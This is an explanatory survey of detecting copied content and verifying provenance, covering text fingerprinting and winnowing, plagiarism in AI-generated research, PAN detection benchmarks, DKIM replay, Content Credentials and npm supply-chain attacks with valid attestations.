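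Sometimes a defender can create the context needed to detect reuse. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, consider an attacker who records a factory's sensor readings and later feeds them back to the operators in place of the live ones. If the factory is running steadily, the old readings have the same statistics as the new ones, so inspecting them may reveal nothing. The defense is to add small random changes to the factory's controls. The operators know the changes, so they can check whether the readings respond to them. A recording contains the response to earlier changes instead. Larger changes make the replay easier to detect but disturb the factory more.

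Schnell suggests something similar for essays. A teacher can ask why the student chose an example, or whether the argument still works under a new assumption. The essay is the same whoever wrote it, but the answers may differ. The answers can mislead, since a student who wrote the essay may answer badly under time pressure, and one who didn't may have studied it well. A forum could also ask whoever posted the router comment a follow-up question, though doing this for every comment would be impractical.

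### Many items from one sender

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that Sadasivan and colleagues' limit is too pessimistic when a defender can collect many texts from the same account, because evidence that may be weak in each text accumulates. If the texts are independent and TV for a single text is above zero, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the number of texts needed is on the order of 1/TV².

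In the table of jokes, questions and explanations, TV is 0.1, so one comment gives almost no evidence about its sender. Out of 100 comments, an honest member would post about 20 explanations, with a standard deviation of 4, and someone who only recycles would post about 30. These ranges still overlap somewhat. Out of 1,000 comments, the expected counts are 200 and 300, with standard deviations of about 13 and 14, so the two would almost never be confused.

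Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on human passages and passages written by GPT-2, an early language model. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two passages from the same source instead of one.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples may not be available, because sentences in one document tend to resemble each other and a teacher can't ask for dozens of essays to check one. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to related texts, but detection then requires more texts to reach the same accuracy, because each adds less new information.

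Mixing recycled comments with honest ones also weakens the evidence. If only one in ten of an account's comments is recycled, TV per comment falls to a tenth, from 0.1 to 0.01 in the example. The number of comments needed then rises from roughly 100 to roughly 10,000, a total few people reach.

If TV is exactly zero, independent sampling doesn't help, because each new item has a content ratio of 1 and so leaves the odds unchanged. Similarly, tossing two fair coins a million times each and counting heads wouldn't tell them apart.

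A sender's items are usually related to each other, though, and the relationship can be informative even when each item alone is not. In a hypothetical forum, half of the members use British spelling, half use American, and nobody mixes the two. Everyone posts equally often, and a copier reposts old comments picked at random from the whole archive. A single comment from the copier is equally likely to have either spelling, as is one from a randomly chosen honest member, so the spelling of one comment is no evidence of copying.

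If the defender instead compares ten comments from one account, an honest member's spelling is the same in all ten. The copier's comments come from many authors, so the chance that all ten match is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 500. By flagging accounts with mixed spelling, the defender can catch almost every such copier without flagging an honest member.

Real people are less consistent, and some switch spelling to suit their readers. A copier who took everything from one author would pass this test. A defender could also compare many other patterns across an account's items, such as topic and timing. No such comparison helps against a plagiarist who submits a single essay and has no earlier work on file.

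## Originality: comparing an item with what already exists

A teacher who has only one essay from a student can still test its originality by comparing it with other people's writing. Originality is separate from quality and truth. A monitor can judge an essay's quality from the text itself and check its claims against the facts, but to judge its originality, the monitor must compare it with what existed before. The router comment was clear and correct both times it appeared on the forum, but original only the first time. A new conspiracy theory is original even if it is false.

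"Original" can mean either that nobody produced the item before or that the sender didn't copy it. A student who works out a known proof without help has done original work only in the second sense. An accusation of plagiarism is a claim about where the sender got the item, but copy detection measures how closely the item resembles earlier ones, which can happen for reasons other than copying.

### Exact hashes and Slashdot's filter

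The simplest copy detector uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called a hash. Hashes are fast to compare. The same text always produces the same hash, and two different texts almost always produce different hashes, even if they differ by only one character.

Slashdot's filter of March 2001 compared hashes of this kind, and copiers got around it with changes as small as one extra space. Of the 28 copies that Oostendorp and Sami identified from before the filter, 26 were exact. Of the 707 later copies, 618 (87%) differed from the original only in punctuation or spacing. The filter may have discouraged some people from copying at all, but the study didn't measure this. The study's search also favored near-exact copies, so it probably missed many reworded ones.

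Removing spaces and punctuation before computing the hash would have exposed all 618. Copy detectors usually start with a cleanup like this. To evade it, copiers would have had to change a word, which would also have changed the hash of the whole comment and prevented a match.

### Overlapping sequences

A detector can tolerate small edits by comparing every run of k consecutive characters in a text, called a k-gram. With k = 5, "restart" gives "resta", "estar" and "start". Changing one letter affects at most k of these runs, so most of a long comment still matches. The same method works with runs of words.

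There is more than one way to turn the matches into a score. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct k-grams that two texts share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Containment instead divides the number of shared k-grams by the number in one of the texts. Suppose someone pastes a comment with 200 distinct k-grams into an article that then has 2,000. The Jaccard similarity is 10%, but the containment of the comment in the article is 100%. Adding new text to the article would lower the Jaccard similarity but not the containment, so containment is the better measure for excerpts.

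### Winnowing

A text has nearly as many k-grams as characters, so storing a hash of each one would make the index larger than the archive. The detector has to keep only a small share of the hashes, and it must keep the same ones for a copied passage as for the original. Keeping every fiftieth hash fails because one extra character at the start of the copy shifts all the positions. Keeping only hashes divisible by 50 avoids that problem, but it can leave long gaps in which a copied passage goes unnoticed.

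*Winnowing*, by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, closed the gaps by having the detector keep the smallest hash in each window of w consecutive hashes, or the rightmost of the smallest if there is a tie. The hashes it keeps are the text's fingerprints.

Take k = 5, w = 4 and the advice "Restart the router". Without the spaces and the capital letter, it has 16 letters and 12 k-grams. The hashes here are made up:

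| k-gram | Hash | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| resta | 62 | |
| estar | 35 | |
| start | 81 | |
| tartt | 17 | yes |
| artth | 54 | |
| rtthe | 90 | |
| tther | 28 | yes |
| thero | 73 | |
| herou | 46 | |
| erout | 12 | yes |
| route | 68 | |
| outer | 39 | |

The first window holds 62, 35, 81 and 17, so the detector keeps the smallest hash, 17, which is also the smallest in the next three windows. The fifth window (54, 90, 28, 73) adds 28. The seventh (28, 73, 46, 12) adds 12, which is the smallest in every window after that.

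Suppose someone else writes "Try to restart the modem". The two texts share the ten-letter run "restartthe" and therefore the first six hashes in the table. Every window of four within those six has 17 as its smallest hash, so the detector also keeps 17 for the second text and finds the match.

Winnowing always detects a shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters, which is 8 in this example. A run of that length contains exactly w k-grams, enough to fill one window. Winnowing selects a hash based only on the window's contents, so it keeps the same one for both texts. It never matches runs shorter than k, and it may miss runs of intermediate length.

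Ten matching letters would not suggest copying, so real detectors use a larger k. In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues set k to 50 and w to 100, which guarantees finding shared runs of at least 149 characters. The detector kept about 2% of 1.94 billion hashes. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 instead took about the same space but left one stretch of more than 29,900 characters without a fingerprint.

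Schleimer and colleagues also report that MOSS, a fingerprinting service for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments, seems to produce no false positives. They appear to mean that the matching text really was in both students' work, which doesn't explain why both wrote it.

### Matching by meaning

"Turn the modem off and on again" gives much the same advice as "Restart the router", but the two share no run of five letters. A detector can catch such a paraphrase by comparing the texts' embeddings. It measures the angle between them, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and flags pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. Two people who independently give the same advice will also score high.

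Images have the same problem. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, warn that general-purpose image embeddings may match different photographs of the same object. In their tests of image fingerprints, near-copies in a product catalog caused most of the false matches.

False matches also increase with the size of the archive, because the detector compares each new item with more old ones. At a rate of one false match per 10 million comparisons, searching 10 million images would still produce one false match per query on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore consider that the highest acceptable rate for a service with millions of items. At that rate, the best fingerprints they tested recognized 75.5% of altered images, and the best of those licensed for commercial use recognized 65.0%.

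### Thresholds and credit

Oostendorp and Sami suggest that a site like Slashdot could replace exact matching with a distance threshold and reject or penalize any comment too close to an earlier one. Copiers would have to change more of the comment, which takes effort and may make it worse. The site could also merge near-copies into one group instead of banning them.

Honest comments are more likely to be caught as the threshold widens. Even long stretches of identical text are weak evidence of plagiarism on a forum. Only 0.4% of the matching pairs from the Slashdot search met the study's conditions. Some of the rest were probably plagiarism too, but a filter that rejected them all would have blocked many people quoting a source or reposting a protest text. Oostendorp and Sami also expect an arms race in which copiers keep finding changes that the distance measure misses.

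Their other main proposal is to make copying less rewarding. An author would earn credit only for the improvement over the most similar earlier item:

credit = rating of the new item − rating of the nearest earlier item

A copy that scores 5 earns nothing if the original also scored 5. In the Slashdot study, every original scored at least 4 and the copies averaged 2.15, so under this rule the average copy would have lost its poster at least 1.85 points if the site had found the original.

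The rule can also penalize honest work. If a newcomer explains router trouble in their own words and scores 4, but a similar older explanation scored 5, the newcomer loses one point. Posting nothing would have been better for their reputation. A minimum credit of zero would prevent that loss, although the newcomer would still gain nothing from a useful answer. Oostendorp and Sami mention using a weighted average of all similar earlier items instead, which would reduce the effect of a single high-scoring one. Either version still rewards someone who copies a good comment that readers overlooked the first time.

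Human moderators could look at the nearest earlier items and decide whether a match is a quotation or plagiarism. They may do this better than software, but checking takes time away from their other work, and copiers could try to become moderators. Oostendorp and Sami didn't test any of these proposals on their data, because copiers would change their methods once a site adopted one.

### YouTube's ranking of re-uploads

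YouTube took a similar approach to rewards on October 1, 2026, when it announced a change to how it recommends Shorts, its short vertical videos. *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company will favor original videos and reduce the reach of clips that people re-upload from other creators without adding anything. Channels that mainly re-upload will probably reach fewer viewers. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) describes the change as in line with recent ones at Meta and X.

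Reuse remains acceptable if the creator contributes something. Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts*, gives commentary, editing and storytelling as examples, and expects creators who cut clips from their own long videos to be unaffected. After finding a match, YouTube must therefore also work out whether both videos belong to the same creator and whether the changes amount to a contribution. Adding a border presumably isn't a contribution, but there is no obvious point at which editing becomes original.

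Judging a channel by what it mainly does makes a single mistaken match less damaging. Lower reach is a milder penalty than removal, but it is harder to notice. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube provided no start date, no recovery period and no screen where a channel can check its status. A creator whose views fall may not know whether the cause is a mistaken match or a lack of interest from viewers.

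### Plagiarism in AI-generated research

Scientific plagiarism is harder to detect because someone can describe a copied method in entirely new words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on topics the experts knew well, and took the other 14 from earlier studies that had presented them as showcases of AI research.

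The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the proposed method corresponded step for step to one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it combined two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, including five of the 14 showcase examples. Another six cases, in which the source authors could not be reached, bring the total to 36%.

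Judging from the published counts, source authors responded about 18 documents in the confirmation step and lowered the score below 4 for six of them. Since people rarely have a reason to understate how much others copied from them, the experts had probably been too ready to find plagiarism, a bias that Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge. If the six other cases, which remain unconfirmed, held up at the same rate, the total would be 16 documents, or 32%. The experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. They didn't examine human-written proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether AI plagiarizes more than people do.

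To test automated detectors, Gupta and Pruthi then had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as research proposals that hid their source. They asked two language models to detect the plagiarism under three conditions. They tested OpenScholar, an academic search system, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, on only 36 of the proposals because each check took manual work.

| Detector | Proposals | Detected |
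|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 480 | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the source paper | 480 | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 480 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 480 | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a literature search | 480 | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, with a literature search | 480 | 68.5% |
| OpenScholar | 36 | 0% |
| Turnitin | 36 | 0% |

When given the source, both models usually recognized the plagiarism, each missing it in about 11% of cases. Their main difficulty was finding the source. If they recognized a source equally well after finding it themselves, dividing each model's detection rate with search by its rate when given the source gives a rough estimate of how often the search succeeded: 58% for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the proposals.

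Zero out of 36 is a poor result, but a detector that succeeds 8% of the time would still score zero in about one such test in twenty. The two services did little better on the real cases that source authors had confirmed. OpenScholar listed the true source for one, and Turnitin for none. All 480 test proposals were plagiarized, so the figures don't measure false alarms, and a program that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%.

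The system that generated the 36 proposals had its own plagiarism check, which searched the literature and used a language model to compare the results with each proposal. The check removed only about 1% of proposals. The documents that later received a 5 had passed checks of this kind.

### Newer tests on machine-written plagiarism

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, revived its plagiarism task in 2025. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers took pairs of scientific papers on related subjects and replaced paragraphs in one with machine paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. The detectors already had both papers, so they only had to match the paragraphs.

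The organizers also ran the detectors on an older PAN dataset from 2012. Recall is the share of copied text a detector found, and precision is the share of its flagged text that was really copied:

| Detector | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2012 | Precision, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Word-overlap method from 2012 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
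| Foshan University's sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Embeddings found most of the paraphrased text, while the older method, which looks for overlapping word sequences, missed nearly all of it. On the 2012 data, the older method was almost always right when it flagged something, while Foshan University's detector was nearly useless. Part of the drop in performance occurred because Linq compared whole paragraphs, which didn't suit the older dataset. Still, defenders shouldn't assume that a threshold chosen for one kind of plagiarism will work for another.

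Some detectors also flagged AI-edited text as plagiarism. The organizers had included genuine paragraphs that a language model had only reworded, and an embedding detector based on Llama flagged these about twice as often as the plagiarized ones. Greiner-Petter and colleagues suspect that the paired papers were so similar in subject that some detectors couldn't distinguish copied paragraphs from related ones. They also call their own dataset unrealistic, since plagiarists don't usually start with a finished paper and swap in paragraphs from another.

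The 2026 competition added the step at which the detectors had failed in Gupta and Pruthi's study. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026), language models combined two to four papers into a new one, and the detectors had to find those sources among about 100,000 articles. The main test included 200 of these generated papers.

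PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026) lists the scores of three simple methods on its main measure, nDCG@10, which is higher when the right sources appear near the top of the first ten results and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Keyword search scored 0.553, embeddings scored 0.391, and matching the numbers that appear in the texts scored 0.184. The organizers tried numbers because language models rarely change them when paraphrasing. The low score for embeddings contrasts with 2025, perhaps because one embedding of a long paper combines its several sources.

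The winning team scored 0.799. It found 85% of the sources in its first ten results and 96% in its first hundred. It combined keyword search with embeddings and searched for each sentence of the suspicious paper separately. This worked better than searching for longer passages because a single sentence is more likely to come from only one source.

This is a large improvement on the searches in Gupta and Pruthi's study, but the task was easier in some ways. Every source was in the collection, and every suspicious paper was plagiarized, so the task didn't measure false accusations. The organizers had also chosen papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources.

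Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, tried to measure dependence on a source more directly. They asked how much easier a suspicious text P becomes for a language model to predict after the model has read a candidate source S:

gain = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

The gain is the sum of the contributions from each word, or piece of a word, in P. If the source raises the probability of a word from 1/64 to 1/4, that word contributes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Common phrases contribute little because the model can predict them without the source. To check that the gain came from copied material, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the source with unrelated news text. The gain for plagiarized passages shrank as they replaced more of the source, while the gain for new passages stayed near zero.

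On pairs of papers from the 2025 competition, the method found 97% of the plagiarized pairs, and 92% of its flags were correct. On the 2026 task it scored 0.83, slightly above the winning team. Guo and colleagues also tested it on pairs of news articles about the same event, where it reported reuse in only 0.125% of pairs. At that rate, comparing an item with 1,000 equally similar articles would still produce about one false match. Guo and colleagues describe the gain as evidence of dependence, but caution that it doesn't prove where a text came from or what its author intended.

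It also doesn't show who copied whom. By Bayes' rule, p(P | S)/p(P) equals p(S | P)/p(S), so a perfectly consistent model would give the same total gain in both directions. A defender needs reliable dates to know which text came first.

### When the source is missing or translated

Copy detection can't find a source that isn't in the archive. A student may submit an essay that a friend wrote privately, or a forum member may repost a comment that its author has deleted. Style-based plagiarism detection looks for changes in the writing instead, so it needs no source, but its evidence is less direct.

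Failing to find a match is weaker evidence of originality than it seems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an essay is copied, the archive holds half of the likely sources, and the detector finds 90% of copies whose source is in the archive. The detector will find 45% of all copies. If it finds no match, the chance that the essay is copied falls only to about 6%.

A site could keep fingerprints of deleted comments to recognize copies later. This raises a privacy problem, because a fingerprint may reveal some of what the commenter wanted to remove. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed recognizable pictures from several widely used types of image fingerprint.

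Translation removes nearly all the character sequences a copy shares with its source, so character matching can miss the copy even when the source is in the archive. A detector could translate everything into one language before comparing, or use embeddings trained on several languages. The copy would then resemble a paraphrase, with the same risk of matching independent work. Numbers and names usually survive translation, but number matching scored low at PAN, so they are probably better used to support other evidence than alone. Guo and colleagues note that PAN's earlier competitions included translated and summarized passages, and that heavily disguised reuse remained difficult to detect.

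### Borrowed ideas, coincidence and boilerplate

The plagiarized proposal that experts missed in an earlier study used the term "resonance graph" for its source's "weighted adjacency matrix", but the steps of the method matched one for one. Most borrowing of ideas is less clear-cut. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, the most common score was 3, which experts gave to 16 of the 50 documents. It meant that the method was fairly similar to existing ones but didn't correspond exactly to any small set of papers. A detector that has to label such cases "copied" or "original" is likely to make many mistakes, so showing a reviewer the closest sources and the matching parts would be more useful.

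People working on the same problem can arrive at the same idea independently. A match in the sensible parts of a solution is weak evidence of copying, because there may be few good ways to solve the problem. Matches in arbitrary details, such as the same typing error or the same unusual order of examples, are stronger evidence. A short comment such as "Thanks, that fixed it" will match thousands of others by coincidence, and adjusting the similarity threshold cannot separate the copied ones from the rest.

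Boilerplate is an exception to the rule that long matches are suspicious. Two software projects may share several hundred words because both include the same license. Schleimer and colleagues assume that a suitable sequence length k can exclude common phrases, but a license is far longer than any practical k. The frequency of a sequence is a better clue. In the 20,000 web pages they examined, 82% of the fingerprints occurred only once, while one sequence occurred 3,270 times. A detector can ignore sequences that appear in very many documents, or remove known templates before comparing. But a comment that hundreds of accounts have copied will also be common, so the defender should check whether people are expected to reuse a frequent sequence before ignoring it.

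## Provenance: what a signed record of origin proves

Copy detection needs reliable dates to tell an original from its copy. Provenance, the record of an item's origin and history, can supply them. If a forum signs and dates every comment on arrival, the original router comment will have an earlier date than the copy, and the copier can't backdate the copy without the forum's help.

The record for the copy would also be accurate. It would show that a particular account posted those words on a particular day, but not that the account's owner wrote them, because anyone can sign someone else's work. A record of origin also doesn't show that a claim is true, that a program is safe to run or that the sender had permission to use the material. For example, a photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene, and a company can sign a program with a security hole. The origin helps answer these questions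 only if the verifier knows something about the source, such as that a newspaper checks its photographs.

### How signatures and attestations work

A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Signing and checking an item takes four steps:

1. The signer computes a hash of the item, with a function for which nobody can in practice find two items that have the same hash.
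2. The signer uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The verifier computes the hash of the item that arrived.
4. The verifier uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.

The last step fails if anyone has changed even one character. If it succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed exactly this item. The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. Email systems look up the sender's public key in the domain name system. Cameras and build servers usually rely on certificates, in which an organization the verifier trusts vouches for the key owner's identity.

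An attestation is a signed statement that contains an item's hash and a claim about the item, such as "this build server made this file from this source code". The signature covers both. The verifier checks the hash and the signature, then decides whether the signer is entitled to make the claim and whether the claim meets the verifier's requirements. Cryptography can't settle the last two questions. An attestation that a stranger built a file on a home laptop may be valid, but a bank would have good reason to refuse the file.

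### Email, media and software

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets an internet domain sign the email it sends. Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), do something similar for photographs, video and other media. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for recording how software was built.

| | DKIM | Content Credentials | SLSA build provenance |
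|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The sending domain | A camera, app or publisher | The build platform |
| What the signature covers | The message body and selected headers | The media data and statements about its capture and editing | The file's hash, its source and the build process |
| Tampering it reveals | Changes to the signed text | Changes to the image or its record | A substituted file |
| What it leaves open | Whom the sender meant to reach | Whether the caption is true | Whether the source code is safe |

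The best argument for DKIM is that a spammer who copies a bank's email word for word can't sign it with the bank's key, even though a content monitor might find nothing wrong with the copy. Chuang, Crocker and colleagues (2023) explain in *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* that the signature also gives receivers a stable identity to judge. Receivers can build a reputation for each domain from the mail it has signed, without blaming it for mail that others forged.

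Content Credentials are most useful when an editor receives a photograph from a stranger, because the editor can rarely establish its history from the pixels alone. Their signed record, called a manifest, can include the device, the time of capture and any later edits. It also contains a hash of the image data, so a verifier can tell if someone has altered the picture since the last signature. Compatible editing software can add its own signed entry and keep the earlier one.

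For software, a valid attestation links a package to its source repository and to the system that built it. An attacker who uploads an impostor package can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository. According to SLSA (2026), its second build level provides this protection. The third level adds isolation, so one build can't influence another or reach the platform's signing keys.

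### Replaying a signed email

DKIM covers the message but not its envelope, the delivery instructions that mail servers pass to each other. The envelope can list people who don't appear in the message's "To" line, which is how blind copies work. Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2025) point out in *DKIM2* that someone can therefore receive a validly signed email when nothing in the signed part shows that the sender meant it for them.

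Replay means presenting a validly signed item again, to an audience or at a time its signer did not intend. In a DKIM replay attack, a spammer gets a reputable mail service to sign one message and then sends that message to thousands or millions of other people. The signature remains valid because the signed parts haven't changed. Any limit the mail service sets on how much each customer can send doesn't stop the attack, because the spammer sends only one message through the service.

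According to Chuang and colleagues, an individual replayed message is indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Receivers may eventually notice a flood of spam with the service's signature and lower the service's reputation. Honest mail from its other customers then starts going to spam folders.

In 2025, scammers sent people a message from a Google address about a supposed subpoena. It carried a real Google signature because the scammers had got their own text into an automated alert that Google signed, then replayed the alert to their targets. The UK consumer organization Which? reported that the scammers had got past Google's filters, and described this as spoofing even though the signature was real.

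Chuang and colleagues considered several defenses, all with drawbacks. A receiver could count how often the same signature arrives, but mailing lists and automatic forwarding also produce duplicates. Signatures could expire sooner, but attackers act quickly and legitimate mail needs time to arrive. Signing the recipient's address would stop replay to new addresses but would also cause forwarded mail to fail.

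### Binding an item to its context

An ordinary signature on a message m covers H(m), the hash of the message. It proves the same origin wherever the message turns up. A signer who wants to tie the message to a context c, such as a recipient or a product, can sign a hash of both:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m, c))

The verifier recomputes the hash with the context it observes. If that context differs from c, the check fails even if the message is unchanged. The check covers only the parts of the context that the signer included.

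DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), applies this idea to every stage of an email's delivery. Each signature includes a timestamp and the sender and recipient addresses on the envelope. Suppose a shop emails a receipt to Ana's home address, and her provider forwards it to her work address. The shop's signature includes the home address, and the provider adds a second signature that includes the work address. Ana's employer can then check that the path is complete, with each recipient address leading to the next signer.

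If someone replayed the receipt without adding a signature, the envelope address wouldn't match the address in the latest signature. If they added one, their own domain would appear in the path, and receivers could lower that domain's reputation instead of the shop's.

Some legitimate systems send many copies of a message, and *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) includes a flag to mark this. A large mail provider that receives many copies through an intermediary without the flag can suspect a replay, but a small provider that receives only one copy can't detect a replay this way. Forwarders that change a message, for instance by adding a footer, must normally record how to undo the change so that receivers can still check the earlier signatures.

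DKIM2 was still a working draft in November 2026. *DKIM2 Deployment Profile* (2026), a proposal from outside the main drafting group, calls the address binding "a genuine improvement" but argues for a simpler core. Adoption is likely to be the larger obstacle. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues called the time needed to change every mail server "essentially infinite". Older forwarders don't add the new signatures, so legitimate mail they forward can look like a replay. Gondwana and colleagues suggest that receivers keep track of which addresses forward to them and accept mail that comes through them.

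### Captions, test results and product reviews

The ten-year-old flood photograph is an easier case if it has Content Credentials. The record of origin already includes the capture date, so no extra binding is necessary. A reader still has to open the record to see that the photograph was taken ten years before today's storm.

The record is less useful if the caption gives the right date but the wrong street. Photographers often have good reasons to leave out the location, and the camera can't record a caption that is written later. A newspaper could sign the photograph and caption together, so that no one could change the caption and keep the newspaper's signature. But someone who wants a different caption can post the picture without that signature.

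Binding test results to software is easier. If a testing service signs its results together with the hash of the version it tested, a verifier can immediately see when someone has attached last month's results to this month's version.

Authentic reviews can also appear on the wrong product. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Bountiful, a maker of vitamins and supplements, had got Amazon to list new products as variations of established ones. Variations are meant for differences such as size or flavor within the same product, and Amazon shows their reviews together. The new supplements therefore appeared with ratings and reviews that customers had given to other products. Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000 to settle.

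All of those reviews could have been honest. If each customer had signed the text and star rating, the signatures would still have been valid on the new product's page. Signing a product identifier as well could have exposed the move, but only if it was the right one. A shared listing's number would match every product on the listing. A code for one exact package might stop matching when the company changed the label, and honest reviews would be lost.

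Deciding which products are similar enough to share reviews takes judgment, and a signature can only record that decision. The FTC's 2024 rule against fake reviews left out a proposed ban on reusing reviews for a "substantially different product".

### When the signer is wrong

Binding doesn't help if the signer's statement is false. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could add valid Content Credentials to a picture it hadn't taken. The flaw was in a mode that combines several exposures into one image.

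Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued so that verifiers would stop trusting them. Revocation could not single out the false pictures, because their signatures were just as valid as those on honest photographers' work. Verifiers that honor the revocation therefore stop trusting the honest photographers' pictures too, and it has no effect on verifiers that never check for it.

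### The TanStack packages

A similar problem affected software on May 11, 2026, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites, which developers download from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys from the computers of people who installed them.

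The packages had cryptographically valid attestations. Each listed the correct repository, build service and release process, because the attacker's code was running inside TanStack's own release system. According to SLSA, these attestations were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

TanStack used trusted publishing, in which a release system gets a short-lived credential from the registry instead of storing a permanent password. GitHub, which owns npm, had promised in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". The attacker still obtained a working credential and published with it.

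TanStack learned of the attack from outside, since it had no alerts on its own releases. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives two slightly different accounts of the discovery. Its summary credits ashishkurmi, a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, with detecting the packages within 20 minutes. Its timeline instead names carlini and puts the public report at about 19:50 UTC, 24 to 29 minutes after the two batches appeared. The report, *Several npm latest releases are compromised* (2026), is under ashishkurmi's name.

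StepSecurity automatically scans every new release on the major registries, and one of the TanStack packages set off several detectors within minutes (Kurmi, 2026, *TanStack npm Packages Compromised*). The package contained heavily disguised code, an unexpected script file, a command that ran during installation and text typical of programs that steal credentials. StepSecurity's researchers then investigated.

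In this case, inspecting the content revealed an attack that checking the origin missed. The scanner had a payload to find, whereas a monitor reading the copied router comment has none. Luck also helped, because the malicious code made TanStack's tests fail. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

People could still install nearly all of the malicious versions after they were found, because npm's rules prevented TanStack from withdrawing a version that other packages depended on. TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove them.

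### How SLSA's maintainers replied

Several news reports described the attestations as meeting SLSA's third build level. SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only the second, which doesn't require isolation between builds. They argue that a platform meeting the third level would have prevented this attack.

An attestation records what the build platform observed. If an attacker's code is already running there, the record can be accurate even though the package is malicious. A user who checked for the expected builder, repository and release process would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages.

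SLSA suggests two other checks that could have helped. One is an alert when a release run fails but packages appear on npm during it. This happened in both release runs, so the alert could have exposed the attack within minutes, though it would miss an attacker whose code didn't break the tests. The other is for independent parties to rebuild the package from the same source on their own computers. If builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same file, a difference suggests that someone interfered with one of them.

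### Red Hat's packages in June

On June 1, 2026, the software company Red Hat disclosed that attackers had compromised packages it publishes on npm. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) lists 32 affected packages and attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account, which someone used to make unauthorized changes to the company's repositories. Red Hat found no compromised versions in its products.

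The bulletin doesn't discuss attestations, but Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the malicious packages had valid ones. As in the TanStack incident, a legitimate build system produced a genuine record of origin for a malicious package.

Unlike TanStack's, Red Hat's repositories already contained the harmful changes when the builds began. Isolating builds from each other, SLSA's main remedy for the TanStack attack, probably wouldn't have stopped this one. Rebuilding might not have helped either, because an independent builder starting from the same altered source could have reproduced the malware.

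SLSA has separate requirements for source code, which call for records such as who made a change and whether it met the project's review rules. A user could refuse any package whose changes lacked the required review. That would make a single stolen account less useful to an attacker, but reviewers can approve harmful code by mistake, and a trusted maintainer can add it deliberately, as in the xz backdoor of 2024.

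### Approval and delay on npm

GitHub has responded by changing both npm and GitHub Actions, its service for automated builds and releases. GitHub (2026) mentions neither TanStack nor attestations in its review of the changes from March to July. The most relevant change is staged publishing, which became generally available eleven days after the TanStack attack. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), new versions wait in a queue until a maintainer approves them with a second authentication step, even if they come from a trusted release system.

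A TanStack maintainer would probably have been surprised to find dozens of unplanned releases waiting for approval, but one malicious release among the usual ones would be easier to approve by habit. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends allowing automated systems to stage packages but not publish them directly. By then npm had also added a content monitor to its provenance checks by scanning packages for malware at publication.

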